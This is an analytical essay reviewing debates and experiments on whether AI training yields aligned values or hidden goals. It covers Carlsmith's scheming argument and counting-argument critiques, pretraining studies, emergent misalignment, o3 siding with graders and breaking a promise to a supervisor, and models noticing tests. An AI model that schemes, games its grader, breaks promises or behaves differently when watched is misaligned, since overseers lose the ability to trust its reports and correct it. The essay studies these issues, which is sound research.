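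Soares replied that this confuses an AI's ability to work out what humans want with its caring about what they want. Nobody disputes the ability. Carlsmith's 2021 report draws the same distinction. Soares imagines developers who train an AI to reproduce the thoughts of the mathematician John von Neumann in many situations. The AI learns to think like him, and one day applies this skill to its own position. It notices that it isn't human and that strange beings are trying to use it, so it decides to find out what it really wants before helping them. Von Neumann might well have reasoned the same way in its place. The AI has learned his way of thinking without acquiring the motives that made his thinking safe for other people.

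Pope denied that he and Belrose had confused understanding human values with caring about them. They had argued that human values are easy for a model to internalize and connect to its decisions, easier than other things it might base its decisions on. This is a better argument than the one Soares attacked, but it needs evidence about what models base their decisions on. A model's correct answers to moral questions don't provide that evidence, because a model that understood morality but didn't care about it could give the same answers.

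Carlsmith returned to the question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), arguing mainly with pessimists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and make a world humans would find worthless.

Carlsmith partly agrees with Belrose and Pope on several points. Because developers first train models on a vast amount of human writing, the models need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. A model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks that having it so early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives. By contrast, evolution couldn't have made humans directly desire genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no such concept.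 He also finds it notable that basic training on human feedback has produced good behaviour so easily, and that this behaviour carries over fairly well to new situations. He thinks people who count a chatbot's alarming outburst as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the rarity of such outbursts as evidence that it is easier.

Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that AIs' motives will turn out to be strange rather than human. He is hopeful mainly because he thinks safety requires less than human values. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be honest in every situation that matters, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched cases and both be trustworthy. He compares this to an image classifier, which can recognise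 cats reliably in ordinary use without matching the human concept of a cat exactly. The difference might matter a great deal, though, if someone used the classifier to search for the most catlike image possible. Similarly, small errors in an AI's values could be disastrous if it optimizes the whole future, but an AI that only has to recognise and reject attempts to seize power can be reliable despite them.

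This argument would lower the bar for practical PS-alignment even if Belrose and Pope were wrong about how models learn values. But Carlsmith attaches conditions. Developers have to get an AI to follow instructions where it has no chance to go rogue, evaluate accurately whether it follows them, and make sure that it isn't faking. Its obedience then has to carry over to situations where it could go rogue, and the instructions there have to rule out the dangerous options. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about writing such instructions but remains very worried about faking, which image classifiers don't do. He also accepts that companies will want some AIs to pursue results over years, and such goals give an AI a reason to break any rule that gets in the way. An AI that gives too little weight to a rule against lying will break it when the stakes are high, and one that gives it too much may be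 too cautious to be useful.

Carlsmith concedes much less for smarter-than-human AI. He thinks it might be possible to rely on such systems to reject power despite strange drives, but he calls this extremely dangerous and writes that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it". He does consider one kind of resemblance to humans important in its own right, which is doing philosophy the way humans do. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) discusses the philosophical questions that AIs will face and that humans can't answer for them.

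### Changing what models read about AI

If models learn values from text, changing the text should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) on four language models of 6.9 billion weights each, trained on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained the first model on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as mock news articles, research papers and science fiction, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

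The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

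| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last row is encouraging for Belrose and Pope. A small addition to the training text made a large difference, even on questions that the added documents didn't cover. Much of that difference remained after all four models had gone through the same chat and safety training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the documents about good AIs then chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Developers could add the documents in the last 1% of training and keep most of the benefit. The documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

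The first two rows are less encouraging, because the model trained on ordinary human writing did worse than the one trained on text with little about AI. Human text contains human values, but also people's expectations of how AIs behave, many of which are bad. Developers may have to choose the training text with some care to get the effect Belrose and Pope describe.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to capable agents. The questions measured what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. For a model that has only learned to predict text, this is close to measuring its behaviour, because such a model writes what it expects to come next. Byrnes similarly observes that language models have no clear built-in distinction between expecting a word and wanting it. But leading developers then train their models with reinforcement learning on long tasks. Tice and colleagues did not do this,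 and the models they tested were too weak to carry out a deception over many steps. Their experiment shows that text can shape the dispositions a small model has when later training begins, but it can't show whether those dispositions would last in an agent that had something to gain by abandoning them.

There is also evidence that later training can undo good behaviour in unexpected ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models further to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about well-behaved AIs didn't protect it against this, though the benefits of that training did survive further training on harmless material.

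Emergent misalignment is some evidence against the claim that a model which learns morality first will stay moral. A model that knows a great deal about good behaviour can still start behaving badly in many situations after narrow training. This doesn't show that capable agents will turn against people by default, since the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples. Researchers have also found partial remedies, such as inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit instruction to behave badly to the training examples so that the model is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks.

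### Copies, resets and stronger systems

The pretraining experiment illustrates Belrose and Pope's point about testing. The researchers made four versions of a model that differed mainly in a small part of their training data, and asked them all the same questions, which nobody could do with children. Developers also control all of a model's inputs and can reset it after each test, so that it can't learn from the experiment or adapt to the experimenter.

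Soares expects a capable AI to find ways to tell a simulation from the real world. If it can, more tests won't remove the problem that Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Soares adds that even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, as Newtonian mechanics did at very high energies.

Byrnes's main objection is that Belrose and Pope generalize from language models to all AI. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains and to keep changing their own weights as they think and learn. Even reading a newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one its developers had tested. It might also work out something important just by thinking, without new input, so controlling what it sees would matter less. He asked Belrose and Pope to say that their essay wouldn't apply to this kind of AI.

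Belrose refused in a comment under Byrnes's post, writing, "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and an LLM is a large language model.) She thought the arguments require only that developers align the system by optimizing its internals directly. If a system keeps learning, developers could let it learn in many test environments and see what happens. They could also interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state.

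Her reply works for access to the weights and most of the testing, since neither requires a language model. It works less well for learned values, because a system that learned mainly by trial and error would be much less likely to absorb human concepts early. Today's leading agents fall between such systems and pure language models, since they start as language models but reinforcement learning now shapes them more than it did in 2023.

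Marks was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest humans, but couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope were discussing anything beyond them. Their essay does say that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this could continue up to very high levels of capability. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted the argument provided each generation can ensure the next is really aligned. He thought it might fail if each generation could only keep the next from doing harm through monitoring and other safeguards. If every AI smarter than humans is secretly misaligned and turns on people once its work becomes too hard for them to check, the safeguards could work for several generations and people could still end up handing control to a system that nobody had aligned.

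Marks thought this was probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He didn't see how they could put the risk so low without a concrete plan for getting from one generation to the next. Greenblatt was moderately hopeful that roughly human-level AIs could speed up safety research, but noted that they might also speed up the development of more dangerous AI.

Carlsmith's hopes also depend on help from AI. He thinks if the first AIs able to transform research follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 did, people could safely get a lot of alignment research from them. He would want people to use that opportunity to find a way to build superintelligence that doesn't rely on strange and poorly understood drives.

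## Does training produce hidden goals?

Carlsmith's hope of getting alignment research out of early AIs assumes that their obedience is genuine. Much of the optimists' case assumes this too, because feedback and testing only cover what a model does while people are watching. If training often produces models that behave well in order to gain power later, developers couldn't tell whether a system was safe even if it passed every test. Attractive but unsafe systems would also be easy to build, since the training meant to make systems safe would produce them. Good test results therefore could not show that the gap in difficulty described by Carlsmith's premise had closed.

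### What a schemer is

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines how likely training is to produce a schemer, which he defines as a model that understands its own training and tries to score well so that it, or other AIs, will have more power later.

In the maze from Carlsmith's 2021 report, four models with different goals could all reach the exit. The first model's goal is the exit itself, and the second's is the green arrow. The third's is a high score, which it can earn by reaching the exit. The fourth, a schemer, has some other goal, such as filling the world with mazes, and reaches the exit because it predicts that the developers will retrain it otherwise. Carlsmith finds the schemer the scariest because it has the strongest reason to hide its goal and to undermine people's work on making later systems safe.

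To scheme, a model must understand its situation, care about what happens after the "episode" (the stretch of time over which training pushes it to care about results), and believe that scoring well now will lead to more power later. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs that do real work online to meet the first condition by default, but he has doubts about the other two. Until a model knows enough to score well on purpose, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever that goal lowers its score. Even after that, the model may fail to protect its goal, because training keeps adjusting it and its goals may be tangled up with its skills. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which may hurt performance. Developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read.

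Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model trained in the ordinary way would score well in substantial part because it is seeking power. He assumes that the model is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals and understands its situation, and that developers have trained it first on text and then with human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks. He says that he is "just pulling a number from my gut". The estimate also assumes that developers take no special precautions, so it is not a credence in Alignment Difficulty. He thought that fairly simple precautions might help, such as training on shorter tasks, or searching hard for bad goals before the model understands its situation.

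### The counting argument

Much of that 25% comes from something close to the counting argument, which Carlsmith sets out roughly as follows.

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal in order to score well.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to get power.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
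4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because gradient descent might favour one kind of model even if there are many more of the other. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

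Belrose and Pope criticized both versions in a February 2024 essay. They argued that counting possible goals provides no evidence of scheming, and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their first objection is that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should memorize their training data and learn nothing general. Suppose a network has to label ten pictures as cats or dogs, and it is trained on the right labels for six. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the other four. All 16 fit the training data perfectly, but only one is right about every picture. If all 16 were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, and on average it would get two right, no better than guessing. With 100 unseen pictures, the chance of a perfect result would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can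 memorize, by training standard image classifiers to fit completely random labels. But networks given sensible labels usually do well on new pictures, so counting the ways to fit the data is a very bad way to predict which one training will find.

Their second objection is to the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to each possibility when they have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. In a standard example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has an edge under 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, so the chance is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are. Goals are harder to divide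 up than cubes, since wanting paperclips or wanting to help people could each count as one goal or as a thousand more specific ones, such as wanting paperclips of a particular size and colour.

Belrose and Pope also object to the argument's picture of goals, in which a model has a general planning engine and a separate slot for whatever goal training happens to put there. They think that talk of goals mostly summarizes patterns in behaviour. On their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals for practical purposes. Belrose later explained that they were trying to block one defence of the counting argument, which holds that goals are the basic facts that explain behaviour and that the principle of indifference can legitimately be applied to basic facts. They hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will have goals.

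That view of goals fits Carlsmith's practical standard quite well, since both concern only the inputs a system will receive. But those inputs may include a real chance to take power, and a schemer's behaviour in tests is by definition a bad guide to what it would do with that chance.

### What survives

Carlsmith welcomed the essay in a comment, saying it would be "super good news" if the arguments for scheming were all bogus. He thought it had left out two of them. In the first, a model acquires a long-term goal and starts scheming once it understands its situation, like the science system he had described to Garfinkel. In the second, the model already understands its situation, and giving it a schemer's goal is the easiest way for gradient descent to raise its score. The wide variety of goals that would lead to scheming somewhat strengthens both arguments, but they concern the path that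 training takes and not just the number of possible outcomes.

Carlsmith offered an analogy for the memorization case. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, Carlsmith would think it quite likely that Bob ate Chinese food. If the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob played golf last week, someone counting the options would have wrongly guessed that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this tells us much about where Bob ate. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about neural networks could reasonably have taken memorization seriously, and learning that the networks generalize doesn't by itself make scheming unlikely.

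The analogy makes the hazy argument look a little stronger than it is. A city has a thousand Chinese restaurants because people eat in them, so their number is evidence of what diners like. The number of imaginable goals is not evidence of that kind, as Garfinkel's toy car example showed.

Carlsmith's next, stronger point is that the success of neural networks may show that gradient descent favours certain kinds of model, but someone still has to explain which kinds, and why schemers aren't among them. A preference for simple models might not rule schemers out, because a schemer's goal might be simple. If gradient descent instead favours models that do the same thing in training and afterwards, a schemer arguably qualifies, since it pursues the same goal throughout.

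Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there are no clues, most people would spread their suspicion widely. He thought a critic of counting arguments should be able to explain why that is reasonable in the town but not in the case of AI. He argued that a person who books a flight because they want to be in New York has a goal in a robust sense, and that an AI that planned in the same way would too. He agreed that scheming would be a much weirder hypothesis if AIs had goals only in some looser sense.

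Greenblatt objected that Carlsmith had explained the argument Belrose and Pope quoted but had not endorsed it. Belrose answered that the two were criticizing the habit of treating equal probabilities as a safe default, which the hazy version of the argument also relies on. Belrose added that the strict version is at least clear about what is being counted.

Hubinger, who has made a counting argument of his own, thought the comparison with memorization was mathematically mistaken because it counts outcomes instead of the ways of producing them. In the cat and dog example, suppose that programs are strings of 30 bits. The correct rule needs 10 bits, and each of its 15 rivals needs 20 because it has to list exceptions. The remaining bits can be anything, so 2²⁰ strings (about a million) implement the correct rule and only 2¹⁰ (1,024) implement each rival. A program picked at random from these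 would have a 98.6% chance of implementing the correct rule, so by this count we should expect generalization. Belrose saw no reason to think that such reasoning about idealized programs applies to neural networks.

Even if it applies, someone would still have to show that schemers take fewer bits to specify than honest models. Carlsmith doubts that they take many fewer, since a schemer also needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs any advantage from needing fewer bits.

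Belrose and Pope are right to reject the strict counting argument, though neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger defended it in the form they attacked. Refuting an argument for scheming removes one reason for a high estimate, but it isn't evidence that scheming is absent. An estimate as low as 0.1% needs positive evidence that training works against schemers. Their claim that gradient descent removes secret plots would be such evidence if it held for plots that raise a model's score. Carlsmith said that good evidence about what training favours, if it exists, should count for far more than any counting argument.

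### From the coin to the grader

In the best-known experiment on what training favours, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a video-game agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer. That is good news for optimists, though nobody can yet reliably predict what such agents will learn. Because the field lacked a principled account of this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

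Varied data helped because it separated the coin from the end of the level. It can't separate the coin from the score in the same way, since an agent pursuing a high score will go wherever the coin is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this kind of motivation in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its output. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

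A model that reads about a grader in its instructions may infer that it is being tested, so the researchers changed its beliefs through further training. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then tends to use the marks its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

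They did this with four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the model's choices changed much less over the run. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

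Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
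| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did after reading about a grader that rewards finishing, so reading about that grader didn't make it dishonest. Reading about a grader that rewards honesty had a larger effect. The model then kept its word most of the time, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only the 9% figure might have thought the model was fairly honest.

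This may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result while on a training course. The project used versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Reward-seeking might depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning.

### Why reward-seeking is not scheming

A reward-seeker may aim only for a good score on its current task. That requires no plans for the future, and it gains no power over anyone by using single quotation marks or by breaking a promise in order to finish some code. In Carlsmith's terms, these versions of o3 showed misaligned behaviour but not misaligned power-seeking. He also expects reward-seekers to be easier to expose than schemers, because developers can reward them for revealing what they would do.

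The method can't rule out scheming either. A schemer would also follow the grader while the grader could influence its future, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both motives. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models. Training against this behaviour cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. That supports Garfinkel's hopes for consistent penalties, but a model that had only learned which behaviour graders reward would show the same drop.

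The o3 results do show that training can make a model's objectives diverge from its developers' wishes without anyone intending it. This is some evidence for the problems with proxies and search that Carlsmith described in 2021. The results are also relevant to how easy it is to build attractive but unsafe systems, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an aligned model, including on tests of alignment. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how much reward-seeking would survive in a finished product.

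### Which traits spread in training

Some researchers are now replacing arguments about the number of possible goals with measurements of how traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and that these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.54, and the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. If answers spread in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader rises by 0.032 / 0.54, or about 6 percentage points, to 26%. This can happen even if mentioning the grader didn't increase the reward. In the paper's simulations, traits that did not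 increase reward still spread if they tended to occur in answers that were good for other reasons, though traits that never appeared could not spread.

To apply this to scheming, researchers would need to know how often the relevant reasoning appears in a model's early output and how strongly it correlates with high scores. Neither depends on how many goals a schemer could have. Tice and colleagues' findings suggest that how often the reasoning appears may depend partly on what the model's training data says about AIs.

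Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure which pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, reached a similar hypothesis. The reasoning is that each new environment reinforces working out what the grader will reward, because that strategy works in all of them, whereas running to the right works in only one game. If this is correct, varied training, which fixed the problem with the coin, could make reward-seeking more likely.

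Training does not inevitably produce hidden goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise, especially if developers use techniques such as inoculation prompting.

More reinforcement learning may also make tests less informative in models that are not reward-seekers. Olmo 3.1 differs from Olmo 3 only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that the later model remarks roughly twice as often that it may be in a test. Researchers at Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute had already found that such awareness makes models look safer than they are. But an earlier stage of Olmo's training, which taught it to prefer some answers over others, had made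 remarks about being tested much rarer.
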